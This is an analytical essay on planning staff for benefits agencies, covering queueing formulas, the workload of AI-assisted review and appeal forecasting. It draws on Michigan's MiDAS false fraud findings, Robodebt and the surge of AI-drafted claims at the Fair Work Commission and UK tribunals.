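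In an agency with hundreds of interchangeable officers, random variation delays cases by hours at most, so it can't explain waits of several months. Longer waits almost always mean that more work has arrived than staff could do, and moving officers between queues won't fix that.

In practice, officers can do each other's work only if they have the training. The 60 people answering calls in the example can't just take over tribunal cases when the phones are quiet. During Robodebt, staff on Centrelink's general lines counted in the headcount but could do little to clear the disputed debts. A planner should therefore calculate the use rate for each skill as well as for the whole agency.

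### Repeat calls

The 1.5 calls per person in the example include repeat calls. *Fluid Approximation of a Call Center Model with Redials and Reconnects* (Ding, Remerova and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes callers who give up and try again from those who get through and later call back. If nobody gives up, total calls equal first calls divided by (1 − q), where q is the share of answered calls that lead to another. A q of one third gives 1.5 calls per person. If q rises to one half, each person makes two calls on average and the agency needs 20 more officers.

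Planners can overestimate demand by counting every call attempt as a new person. The National Audit Office's press notice, *Taxpayers let down by poor HMRC customer service*, estimated that HMRC answered 16 million of 36.5 million attempted calls in 2023–24. The number of attempts counts someone who tried five times as five people, but using only answered calls would leave out people who never got through.

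Ding and colleagues assumed that the time people have waited doesn't affect their chance of calling back, but in a benefits office it probably does. HMRC estimated that 72 per cent of its calls in 2023–24 were "failure demand", up from 65 per cent in 2018–19. These include calls caused by HMRC's own failures and delays, calls from people chasing progress, and calls caused by customers' own errors, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of delay alone.

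A backlog can create more work because people call to ask about their cases. Suppose 30,000 people are waiting for a review and each calls once every four weeks. At 15 minutes a call, answering them takes 1,875 hours a week, which is all the working time of 75 officers. An agency with 100 officers would have only 25 left to carry out reviews.

Old call figures also don't show how much help people would have asked for if more had been available. *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity* (Zhou, Zhang and Peng, 2026) models automated work in which a few experts diagnose failures. It finds that adding experts could raise or lower the hours of expert help requested, so past requests may not predict demand after an expansion. The tests used simulations and software defects, not benefit claims, but the same problem seems likely in an agency whose letters have omitted the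 helpline number.

### Training, turnover and late appeals

New officers need training before they can work on cases. Suppose the agency with 100 officers recruits another 324 just as the full 9,000 hours of work a week begin to arrive, and trains them for twelve weeks. When training ends, the backlog is 78,000 hours. The full team can do 1,600 hours more than arrive each week, so it takes another 49 weeks to catch up. If every ten recruits need one experienced officer to teach them full-time, the backlog reaches 87,600 hours and takes 55 weeks to clear. Hiring three months late therefore leads to about a year of catching up, even if every recruit works at full speed as soon as training ends.

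Turnover increases the number of people the agency must employ. If a quarter of the 424 officers leave each year, about two leave every week. Their replacements spend twelve weeks in training, so by Little's law about 25 people are in training at any time. The agency has to pay nearly 450 people to have 424 who can decide cases, and more if vacancies take time to fill.

Appeals arrive later than calls, so the first months of an expansion understate how many staff it will need. Suppose internal reviews begin ten weeks after a notice and tribunal work thirty weeks after it. For the first ten weeks of the larger programme, calls and human reviews need 240 officers. Internal reviews then raise this to 320, and tribunal cases later raise it to 360. A manager who settles on 240 because calls are being answered promptly will be 3,000 staff hours short every week once tribunal cases begin.

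The delay also matters when the agency stops sending notices. If it stops all new notices after the programme has run for at least thirty weeks, those already sent will still produce 20,000 hours of internal review and 30,000 hours of tribunal work. That work would occupy 100 officers for 20 weeks, on top of any existing backlog.

### When AI relieves an overloaded team

Agencies often hope that software will also do some of the reviewing. Bartolucci and Vivo modelled when this helps by comparing cases handled entirely by an officer with cases where software prepares a draft and an officer checks it. Some errors get past the check and come back later as corrections, complaints or appeals. The staff time for an AI-assisted case is the checking time plus the expected time spent fixing missed errors, which is the chance that an error gets past the check multiplied by the time it takes to put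 right. However quickly AI writes the draft, it can relieve the team only if this total is less than the time an officer would need without the software.

The 3,000 human reviews a week in the example take 1.5 hours each, or 4,500 hours in total. Suppose the agency has 160 officers for this work, who supply only 4,000 hours a week. Suppose it then introduces software that reads the payslips and drafts a decision, which an officer checks in 0.6 hours. One draft in five contains an error that the officer misses and that later takes 3 hours to correct. The average time per case is then 0.6 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.2 hours, a saving of 0.3 hours.

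The team is 500 hours short, so it has to save 0.3 hours on at least 1,667 of the 3,000 cases, or 56 per cent. Bartolucci and Vivo give this threshold as a general formula:

*minimum AI share = (work arriving − capacity) ÷ (cases × time saved per case)*

Below that share, the backlog still grows. With all 3,000 cases on the AI route, the team has 3,600 hours of work and a use rate of 90 per cent. But if each missed error takes 4.5 hours to correct, the average time per case returns to 1.5 hours, and AI doesn't reduce the team's workload at any share. An agency could plausibly face correction times like that, because missed errors return at the stages that take the most time. In the worked example, an internal review takes 4 hours and a tribunal case takes 10.

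#### When the average falls and the wait rises

AI can also save staff time but still make people wait longer. Bartolucci and Vivo give an example in which an officer working alone needs one hour per case, with little variation. With AI, each case takes half an hour to check, and 15 per cent return for correction. The average falls to 0.85 hours, but a few cases take far longer than the rest, so c² rises from 0.10 to 1.25.

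If cases arrive at an average of 0.5 an hour, their formula gives an average wait of 0.55 hours without AI and 0.71 hours with it. At 0.9 cases an hour, the waits are 4.95 hours without AI and 3.11 hours with it. The waits are equal at about 0.76 cases an hour. Below that rate, the team already has enough spare time, and the occasional long correction adds more to the average wait than the small average saving removes. When the team is almost fully busy, even a small reduction in the average time per case shortens the wait considerably.

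In the basic model, if AI shortens waits at all, sending it more cases always shortens them further, so the shortest wait comes from sending it either every case or none. Bartolucci and Vivo acknowledge that this result depends on all the cases being alike. A benefits agency would probably do better to use AI for people with one employer and regular payslips, and leave the irregular cases to officers.

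#### Errors that never come back

Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI will look more efficient than it is if the work caused by its errors falls on people outside the team. In public benefits, much of that work falls on the recipients. Suppose only half the people affected by the missed errors object. The agency then spends 0.9 hours per case instead of 1.2, and the minimum AI share drops from 56 to 28 per cent, even though the software has not improved. An agency can correct for this by checking a random sample of cases and including the time needed to repair the errors it finds in its calculation.

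Their model also keeps the number of cases fixed, whereas Robodebt multiplied it. For 100 officers to handle 10,000 notices a week, the staff time per notice would have to fall from 0.9 hours to 0.25, which is one 15-minute call per notice and no reviews or appeals. Faster review is unlikely to make up for such a large increase in cases.

*Queue & AI* is theoretical, with simulated examples and no measurements from a public agency. It makes a strong case for what an agency should measure, but planners can't use it to determine whether a particular product will save time. The rare long corrections are the hardest part to estimate, because a short trial may finish before any appear.

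### Where real agencies depart from the models

The simpler formulas assume that cases arrive one by one, but agencies send letters in batches. The 60 telephone officers in the example can answer 1,200 calls a day, exactly enough for the week's 6,000. If 2,000 people ring on the day the letters arrive, 800 won't get through, and many of them will try again the next day. Spreading the letters over the week would avoid much of this backlog without new staff.

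As waits grow, some people ring more often and others give up, so a delay can add work or remove it. If the backlog levels off while the use rate is above 100 per cent, planners should find out whether people have stopped asking for help.

Officials also adapt to staff shortages. The Wisconsin study found that the courts needed 379.1 full-time judges and commissioners and had 348.2, a use rate of about 109 per cent. Under the backlog formula, unfinished work should grow without limit at that rate. Yet most of the officials surveyed said they usually had enough time, though many said this often meant working beyond standard hours. Elsewhere, a shortage may lead to hurried approval instead of a longer queue. The State of Indiana's *Weighted caseload* page also compares staffing with need, listing the number of judicial officers each court needs beside the number it has.

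In some newer models, software controls how much work reaches people. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) proposes sending fewer social media posts to human reviewers when their queue is long. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) sets the number of reviewers and the strictness of the automatic filter together, weighing the cost of hiring against delays. Both mainly use the example of content moderation, where a company can leave a post to the software if its reviewers are busy. A benefits agency can't lawfully turn away an appeal because the queue is long, so it has to control the work earlier, by limiting how many notices it sends.

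## MiDAS and the timing of staff cuts

A staffing calculation is only useful if the officers are still employed when the work arrives. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency laid off about a third of its workforce between August and October 2012. A year later it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), and yearly fraud cases more than doubled. The backlog of appeals peaked in April 2015, two and a half years after the layoffs.

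### The layoffs of 2012

In early August 2012 the agency had about 1,200 workers, including temporary staff hired during the recession, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off* (2012). The state said that caseloads had halved since 2009 and that federal funding had fallen. CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012) also attributed the cuts to the recovering economy. By September officials also said that technology and online services would streamline the work, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan To Cut Staff At Unemployment Offices*. The agency let 177 temporary workers go on 31 August and planned to lay off 255 permanent employees on 1 October. That would leave about 800 people, about 100 of them answering phones in Lansing, and the state expected to save $35 million a year.

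The agency had no capacity to spare on its phone lines when it cut its staff by a third, even though claims had halved. Michigan Public (2012) reported that in August, before the temporary workers left, the agency received more than a million calls and answered fewer than one in ten. Neither the layoffs nor MiDAS can explain that figure, since the first layoffs took effect on the last day of the month and MiDAS came a year later. Kenneth Hreha, an examiner who lost his job on 31 August, said he had to ring 15 times about his own claim before anyone answered.

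### How MiDAS reached a finding of fraud

Michigan hired the software company FAST Enterprises in August 2011 to build MiDAS, a $47 million system. The agency wanted software to decide as many parts of a claim as possible, according to the Sixth Circuit's federal appeals decision in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). MiDAS ran on logic trees, fixed rules that lead from each answer to a result. The agency wrote the rules and FAST coded them.

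The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, described how MiDAS reached fraud findings. When it found a difference between an employer's wage report and a claimant's record, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic letters had 10 days to answer, and everyone else had 14. If no answer came, MiDAS recorded that the person had deliberately misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even when the person indicated that any mistake was unintentional. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for claimants, told Bridge Magazine that one form asked why people thought they were entitled to benefits, and that anyone who ticked "I needed the money" automatically became a fraud case.

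Many of the differences did not exist. Employers reported wages by the quarter and claimants reported them by the week, so the software divided a quarter's pay evenly over 13 weeks, much as Robodebt spread annual income over fortnights. Kevin Grifka, an electrician, earned $9,407.13 before his layoff in February 2014 and nothing for the rest of the quarter, according to his lawsuit. Spread over 13 weeks, this comes to about $724 a week, including weeks when he had no work. The state demanded nearly $13,000 and took a tax refund of about $8,500 before it gave the money back. Another claimant, Khadija Cole, received a notice that put her wages at $733.45 in every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014.

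The agency posted many questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. Patti Jo Cahoo drew benefits until June 2013. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and the system put a questionnaire in her account and emailed her to check the account. A year later, because she had not replied, the agency found that she had committed fraud. It told her to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount, $28,380. She had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS could issue payment demands and start seizing tax refunds, and the agency could garnish wages.

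The evidence on whether people saw these messages is mixed. Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2022), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that someone had checked her account 22 times between the first questionnaire and the fraud finding. But a login doesn't prove that she understood what she had to do. The redesigned questionnaire no longer warned people that the agency would treat a failure to respond as fraud.

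### Calls and appeals after the launch

Michigan recorded 10,535 fraud cases in 2012, 23,385 in 2014 and 25,472 in 2015, according to a University of Michigan analysis that Bridge Magazine published. People who called about their cases often learned little. Jason Doss called five or ten times before he got through. He then waited 45 minutes and was transferred three times, and was told that he owed $84,000.

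State auditors found that about 90 per cent of calls went unanswered during a period in 2014, according to the Michigan House Democrats, then in opposition. The rate was close to that in August 2012, but we can't tell from this how much the layoffs or MiDAS harmed the phone service. When nine calls in ten already fail, even a large rise in demand barely changes the percentage. The agency's records were little help either, because they were incomplete. Auditors later examined 311,186 calls from 2018 and 2019, and for 79 per cent of them the agency could not say whether anyone had answered, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Hello?* (2020).

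FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported from a state audit that the appeals backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. MiDAS had come into use eighteen months earlier. Judges affirmed only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that came before them. The other 92 per cent included reversals, dismissals, modifications and cases sent back to the agency. Steve Gray, a law professor who represented claimants, told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS could send one person five or six notices about eligibility, then a fraud notice for each. One person could therefore have several decisions to appeal.

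Fraud findings probably made up a small part of the backlog. The agency later counted 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period that had gone through appeals, and 62,784 in which the person had not appealed. Unless the agency and the hearings office counted cases very differently, most of the 26,000 appeals concerned other decisions, such as whether someone was eligible for benefits.

Appealing on time did not always stop the agency from collecting money. In December 2014 Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 and appealed through the agency's website. The hearings office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. The agency cancelled the fraud finding that September, after someone reviewed the information he had submitted.

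### What the re-reviews found

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the earlier ones. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency's first results, from December 2016, covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases. Reviewers found that 93 per cent of these computer-only findings were wrong. The agency published interim results for cases with some staff involvement in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and final figures in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

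| Results published | Type of case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Decided by computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017 | Some staff involvement | 14,454 of about 28,000 | 47.5% (6,872) |
| August 2017, final | Decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, final | Referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The final figures, which replace the interim ones, imply that reviewers reversed about 44,100 of 62,784 findings, or 70 per cent. This is close to an error rate because it includes people who never objected, whom an overturn rate at appeal leaves out. People appealed only 7 per cent of the findings, so a planner who looked only at appeals would have missed most of the errors.

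The agency said that in most of the reversed fraud findings, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. They might still have had to repay the benefits, but not a penalty of up to four times the amount. The agency owed a refund in only 13 per cent of the 6,872 reversals in the May 2017 results, partly because it had often not collected any of the penalty.

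Accounts of the case also differ on how many people were affected. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. But in May 2017 the agency used the same figure for everyone whose case it was reviewing, including people whose fraud findings it later confirmed. In August it raised that total to 49,910 and did not publish how many of them it had cleared.

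### What "staff involvement" meant

Judging by reversal rates, the share of wrong findings seems to have been half as large in the cases that went to staff, but staff may not be the reason. Cases were not assigned to staff at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Staff also worked under the same rules as the software. The federal court found that the logic trees required a fraud finding whenever a claimant failed to reply, whether an examiner or MiDAS made the decision.

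In 72 per cent of the 6,872 reversals, the original finding was based on averaged quarterly wages, a practice the U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed. An examiner could not have prevented those errors by reading the file more carefully, because averaging was the agency's policy. The remaining 28 per cent, about 1,920 cases, were 13 per cent of the cases reviewers had checked. They included people who supplied new information when the agency finally reached them, and people whose information had arrived just after the decision. More staff time could have prevented many of these reversals.

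Sometimes an employee did little more than open the case. Employees opened both of Cole's cases, and MiDAS moved each from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds. Hyon Pak answered three paper questionnaires in September 2012, within days of the agency sending them. Two years later, an employee typed his answers into MiDAS and opened the cases, and the software closed them as fraud about four hours later.

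The record of Michelle Davison's case lists employees' names beside almost every step. The post office returned a notice sent to her old address, and she gave the agency her new address in December 2014, but nobody sent her the questionnaire again. Two weeks later, the agency issued another fraud finding. She won her appeal in 2017.

CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, had advised the agency to have an examiner review each decision that the software recommended. This would have put a person in charge of each decision, but examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software, making it less work to agree.

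### The pandemic, the settlements and the new system

In January 2017 Michigan banned fraud findings that no human had verified (Associated Press, 2017). Software could still flag claims faster than people could check them, which left claimants waiting for review. Bridge Michigan reported that during the pandemic the system flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims for possible fraud, freezing payments for weeks or months. One claimant, Tonya Bosman, said she had tried more than 30 times to upload proof of her identity.

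The agency still had about 800,000 fraud investigations open in December 2022. If human review of each took an hour and a half, as in the earlier worked example, 800 officers with 25 productive hours a week would need 60 weeks to finish them, even if they did nothing else.

The lawsuits moved slowly too. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional right to due process. The state then settled that class action for $20 million. It also agreed to pay $55 million in a separate settlement over the agency's recovery of pandemic benefits, bringing the total to $75 million.

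The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency chose uFACTS, a $78 million system from the consulting firm Deloitte, to replace MiDAS, its claims software, as it explained in *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023). In July 2024 it still planned to introduce a new system in 2025, according to its *UIA phone services currently limited due to internet outage* (2024). It is unclear whether the new system had fully replaced MiDAS by 2026. The agency has also changed directors often; Julia Dale, who took over in October 2021, was its eleventh in as many years.

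### How much harm the layoffs did

The false findings came mainly from the agency's rules. If Michigan had kept all 1,200 workers, MiDAS would still have averaged wages and issued decisions at night without anyone reading them. The layoffs mattered more for people who needed help after a false finding. In 2012 the agency had about nine fraud cases per employee. By 2014 it had 29, assuming it still had about 800 staff. The layoffs alone would have raised that ratio by half, while the growth in cases more than doubled it.

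The agency might not have needed many officers to check every fraud finding properly. Its figures show about 67,700 fraud cases over 22 months, or roughly 710 a week. At an hour and a half per case, checking them would have taken 43 fully occupied officers, or 51 at the 85 per cent target. If each check took six hours because an examiner had to obtain weekly pay records, the agency would have needed about 200 officers, still fewer than half the number it had laid off. These estimates leave out flags that an examiner would have dismissed, and the agency found that employers often failed to supply weekly records. But the estimates suggest that Michigan could have afforded to check its accusations, given that the layoffs were supposed to save $35 million a year.

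A budget office might not notice the damage, because the $20 million settlement and the $20.8 million that the agency was refunding by August 2017 together cost little more than one year's expected savings. The accounts also leave out the time and legal fees claimants spent clearing their names. Grifka made three trips to an office with his pay stubs, and another claimant, Robert Nevins, paid a lawyer $2,000.

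### Social Security and Veterans Affairs

The Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions and disability benefits, announced in February 2025 that it would cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000. During 2025 and 2026 it lost judges and other employees and automated more of its phone lines, while its hearing backlog grew. Automated phone lines can tell callers how a claim is progressing, but they can't hear appeals, so the time they save doesn't replace the work of judges who have left.

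Still, staff cuts may not have caused the whole increase in the backlog. To find out, a planner would need monthly figures for new appeals, judges and decisions per judge. Suppose 1,000 judges each decide 40 cases a month, and 40,000 new appeals arrive. If 100 judges leave and nothing else changes, the backlog grows by 4,000 a month, all because of the cut. If new appeals also rise to 42,000, the backlog grows by 6,000 a month, and a third of that growth comes from the extra appeals. Automation might be the cause of those appeals if they challenge decisions that software helped to make, but not if more people have simply applied for benefits.

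The Department of Veterans Affairs uses software to gather evidence for disability claims but says its employees decide every claim. In July 2025, it announced that it expected to lose nearly 30,000 staff by the end of September, mostly through resignations and retirements. Many of its employees work in hospitals, so the total doesn't show how many people are left to decide claims.

The assurance that employees decide every claim is useful, but Michigan's records also listed employees' names beside decisions that fixed rules had already made. The department could support its assurance by publishing how long employees spend on each claim and how often their decisions differ from what the software's evidence suggests. If the time per claim fell as staff left, while the number of claims held steady, employees might still be deciding every claim, but less carefully.

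### When reviewers can leave

An agency should release reviewers only after their work has fallen, and it should measure that work on notices whose appeals have ended. The number who can leave is:

*officers who can leave = current officers − (hours of work per week ÷ productive hours per officer ÷ target use rate)*

Staff hours must cover appeals that have not yet arrived, calls that nobody answered, and the correction of errors affecting people who never objected. The agency can estimate the time needed for those corrections from a random sample. Officers clearing an old backlog have to stay until they finish.

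An agency that uses the formula before its appeals arrive will underestimate how many officers it needs. In the earlier example, it would release 141 of its 424 officers and then need all 141 back.

Suppose new software does reduce the hours per notice, over all stages, from 0.9 to 0.6. The agency then needs 283 officers and can release 141, but only if it keeps sending 10,000 notices a week. If it uses the time saved to send 15,000, it can't release anyone.

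Michigan could not have met this rule before the middle of 2015, because the appeals backlog grew until that April. It had laid off its staff almost three years earlier, when it could only guess how much work MiDAS would save or create.

An agency can't always afford to delay staff cuts. Michigan's federal funding had fallen, and the state might have had to cut staff even without a new computer system. An agency in that position has to send fewer notices. With 283 officers and 0.9 hours of work per notice, the agency in the example could send about 6,700 a week instead of 10,000.

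The rule also applies to each skill separately. If software takes over data entry, the agency can release or retrain data-entry staff, but it still needs its examiners. Relying on resignations to reduce staff makes it harder to keep those examiners, because the people who leave may be the ones who handle appeals. Releasing a whole team too early can cost far more than the half-year's salary spent on keeping one officer six months too long, because the team's replacements need months of training while the backlog grows.

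## Forecasting how many people will appeal

An agency has to hire and train its appeals staff before the appeals arrive, so it needs a forecast. It can multiply the number of new notices by last year's appeal rate. In the worked example, 5 per cent of 10,000 notices a week gives 500 requests for internal review. This method assumes that the next group of people will be as likely to object as the last one, but an expansion usually changes who gets a notice, how it reaches them and the amount demanded.

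### Why past appeal rates mislead

A person who appeals has opened the notice, understood that she can object, disagreed with the decision and filed in time. Multiplying the shares of people who get past each step gives the appeal rate, as in this invented example:

| Step | Old letter | Clearer letter | Clearer letter and easier appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the notice | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Of those, understand that they can appeal | 70% | 90% | 90% |
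| Of those, disagree with the decision | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Of those, appeal in time | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Appeal rate | 4.9% | 8.1% | 16.2% |

The decisions are equally accurate in all three columns. The clearer letter brings 320 more appeals a week at 10,000 notices, and making it easier to appeal then doubles the total. In practice the steps affect one another, since a clearer letter may also convince some people that the decision is right.

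Whether people file in time depends on the deadline, the sum at stake, the cost of appealing and the help available. A debt of A$92 gives someone less reason to appeal than a penalty of $28,380. Appeals per notice may therefore fall when a programme expands to smaller debts and rise when it adds a penalty. Short deadlines shut out people who are ill or still looking for payslips. Fees deter people with little money, and the closure of one advice centre can lower a town's appeal rate even if the agency changes nothing.

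### Rare appeals that usually succeed

Some of the best recent figures on people who don't appeal come from Medicare Advantage plans in the US. Private insurers run these plans as a version of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Nearly all members need the insurer's approval, called prior authorization, before certain treatments. Insurers can use AI to review these requests, but the figures don't separate decisions that involved software.

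*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, counts 4.1 million full or partial denials that year. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of them, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of the denials they reconsidered. That makes about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. Nobody challenged the other 3.6 million denials. If patients and doctors had appealed those too, and insurers had overturned them at the same rate, there would have been about 3.3 million reversals in all, more than eight times the actual number. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true figure should be lower, but the appeals alone can't show how much lower. KFF notes that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked a document.

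The appeal rate ranged from 1.6 per cent of denials at Kaiser to 19.9 per cent at CVS. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, the rate varied about as much between services in 2022. People appealed 19.6 per cent of denials for ambulance transport, and 26.3 per cent of those appeals succeeded. They appealed only 1.5 per cent of denials for medical equipment and supplies, but 63.9 per cent of those appeals succeeded. A low appeal rate is therefore not reliable evidence that the denials were correct.

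The number of appeals can also grow while the appeal rate stays steady. Between 2023 and 2024 the Medicare Advantage rate barely moved, from 11.7 to 11.5 per cent, but insurers denied more requests and the number of appeals rose by about a quarter. The rate was less steady over a longer period, having risen from 7.5 per cent in 2019.

Figures for 2025 are less useful to a planner because insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they received. A reported success rate of zero can mean that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67 per cent of appealed denials. This covers only standard, non-urgent requests, so it doesn't show a fall from 80.7 per cent. The comparable figures were 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care,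 for people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in the federal insurance marketplace. One possible reason for the gap is that an independent body automatically examines every denial that a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds, which gives the insurer a reason to review appeals carefully.

### What a small pilot can predict

Suppose an agency sends 500 notices in a pilot and 25 people appeal, a rate of 5 per cent. Another 500 people might by chance have produced 18 appeals or 33. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for shares in small samples, gives a range for the underlying rate:

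*interval = [p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)*

Here p is the rate in the pilot (0.05), n is the number of notices (500), and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval is about 3.4 to 7.3 per cent. If the agency repeated the pilot many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate. At 10,000 notices a week, the interval gives roughly 340 to 730 appeals a week. Internal reviews take four hours each in the worked example, so the agency would need between 54 and 117 fully occupied officers for that stage alone.

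A pilot needs about four times as many notices to halve the width of the interval. With 2,000 notices and 100 appeals, the interval for the appeal rate is 4.1 to 6.0 per cent.

The formula accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the pilot used a random sample and that the full system will treat people as the pilot did. Robodebt's 2015 pilot had 45 appeals from 2,600 people, which gives a narrow interval of 1.3 to 2.3 per cent, but no calculation on those figures could have allowed for the later move from telephone to website.

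#### Counting before the deadline

A pilot that ends early will undercount appeals. Suppose all 500 notices go out on one day, people have twelve weeks to appeal, and the 25 appeals arrive evenly over that time. After four weeks the agency has received eight and calculates a rate of 1.6 per cent, with an interval of 0.8 to 3.1 per cent. The true rate of 5 per cent is well above that range. If people wait until near the deadline to appeal, the early count will be even lower.

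The safest remedy is to count only notices whose appeal deadline has passed, and to allow for late appeals that reviewers accept. If managers need a figure sooner, they can compare recent notices with earlier ones at the same age. For example, if earlier groups had filed a third of their appeals by the fourth week and a new group has filed eight by then, the agency can expect about 24 in total. This estimate is rough, because each extra early appeal raises it by three.

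#### Checking decisions that nobody appealed

Suppose the agency also takes a random sample of 200 notices that nobody appealed, gets the actual pay records and finds 20 wrong decisions. The error rate in the sample is 10 per cent, with an interval of 6.6 to 14.9 per cent. At full scale, about 9,500 notices a week go unappealed, so about 620 to 1,420 of them would be wrong each week. If 60 per cent of the 500 weekly appeals succeed, they correct only 300 decisions a week. Michigan's re-review of its fraud findings was a larger check of this kind.

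Such a sample also improves the forecast, because people who receive wrong decisions and don't appeal today may do so later. In this example, there are about 950 of them a week. If better help led half of them to appeal, requests for internal review would rise from 500 to 975 a week, and all of the additional requests would contest wrong decisions.

### AI-drafted claims at the Fair Work Commission

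Chatbots now give people much of that help, at little or no cost. The most detailed account of the effect comes from the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. Its cases are mostly workers' claims against employers, not appeals against automated decisions, but applicants face similar obstacles. They have to find out that a remedy exists, write an application and, for unfair dismissal, file it within 21 days.

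For years the Fair Work Commission received about 30,000 to 31,000 applications annually, its president, Justice Adam Hatcher, said in QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission president reveals perfect storm as AI funding cuts hit* (2026). The total rose to 40,190 in 2023–24 and 44,075 in 2024–25. In 2025–26 the commission received 44,039 in ten months, according to its *Changes to processes, systems and information* (2026), and Hatcher expected 53,000 to 54,000 by the end of June. A planner relying on the old figure would have provided for fewer than three fifths of the expected applications.

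In a speech to Victorian barristers on 18 February 2026, Hatcher called AI the principal cause of the rise in claims and said this was "the only reasonable inference", as iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reported. When he tried ChatGPT himself, it produced an unfair dismissal application and a witness statement, with invented details, in under ten minutes. It also suggested he could expect A$15,000 to A$40,000 in compensation, according to Dynamic Business' *AI-written Fair Work claims are surging. Small businesses are paying the price*.

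Hatcher (2026), in *Exposure draft of the Commission’s Guidance Note*, bases his case mainly on two observations. Dismissal claims stopped rising and falling with the labour market at about the time chatbots became popular, and staff found AI-generated language throughout the new applications. Later research for the commission identified ways AI could add cases. Wolters Kluwer (2026) lists three of them: AI directs people who can't claim unfair dismissal towards another type of claim, removes chores that once made people give up, and makes people more confident about applying.

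The Australian government's widening of the commission's powers after 2022 may also explain the growth. But Hatcher said the growth came from the traditional types of claim, according to HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?*, which weakens that explanation. In the commission's research, about 40 per cent of surveyed applicants said they had used AI, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *AI-assisted Fair Work Commission Claims* (2026). If that held for all 53,000 applications, about 21,000 would be AI-assisted, almost as many as the whole increase. AI would then explain nearly all the growth only if hardly any of these people would have applied without it. Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* notes that commission members' estimates ranged from 50 to 75 per cent, so real use may be higher. AI probably caused a good part of the growth, but nobody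 has shown how much.

AI can also lengthen each case. Mondaq's *AI Slop v Fair Work Commission* describes a man whose first notice of appeal was a few brief paragraphs long. After he pasted the decision into Google's AI, he filed a new notice with nine grounds. The appeal bench considered every one and found none arguable. A forecast based only on the number of appeals misses this extra work. Until mid-2025, the commission had met its target of issuing 90 per cent of reserved decisions within twelve weeks, but by February 2026 the share had fallen to 85 per cent.

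### The dispute over cause in Britain

British employment tribunals received 39 per cent more single claims (claims by one person) in 2025–26 than the year before. Between April and June 2026 they received about 14,000 and disposed of about 6,100, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026). About 70,000 were open at the end of June, though the official count may be about 3 per cent too high.

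Judges there are more cautious than Hatcher. Barry Clarke, who heads the employment tribunals in England and Wales, said in March that AI might be making claims more complex, but he called the evidence anecdotal. He saw no obvious explanation for the rise in numbers. The clearest change is in requests for interim relief, an order that can keep a dismissed worker paid until the hearing. Tribunals used to receive about 20 a year in total, and most offices now receive about that many each month, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. The judges linked those requests to AI, but the article's headline goes further and blames AI for the rise in all claims.

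AI can't be the main reason for the backlog. Tribunals received 28 per cent more claims in that spring quarter than a year earlier, but without the increase they would still have received about 10,900 and they finished only 6,100. The number of claims they finished had fallen by 12 per cent in 2025–26. Danielle Parsons, an employment lawyer, told Scottish Legal News that the system had lacked resources for years before people started using chatbots.

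Judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, is closer to the appeals an agency has to plan for. Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, count 2,630 applications in the first half of 2026, against 3,647 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be 44 per cent higher than the 2025 total. The judge in charge of the Administrative Court suspects that people without lawyers are using AI to file claims. Guy and Tomlinson consider this striking, if true, because starting a judicial review takes more effort and money than making a complaint. But caseloads have risen before without AI, and civil applications regularly exceeded 2,000 a year in the 1990s and 2000s. They suggest checking whether judges now refuse permission for a larger share of claims, which could be a sign of weak, machine-written cases.

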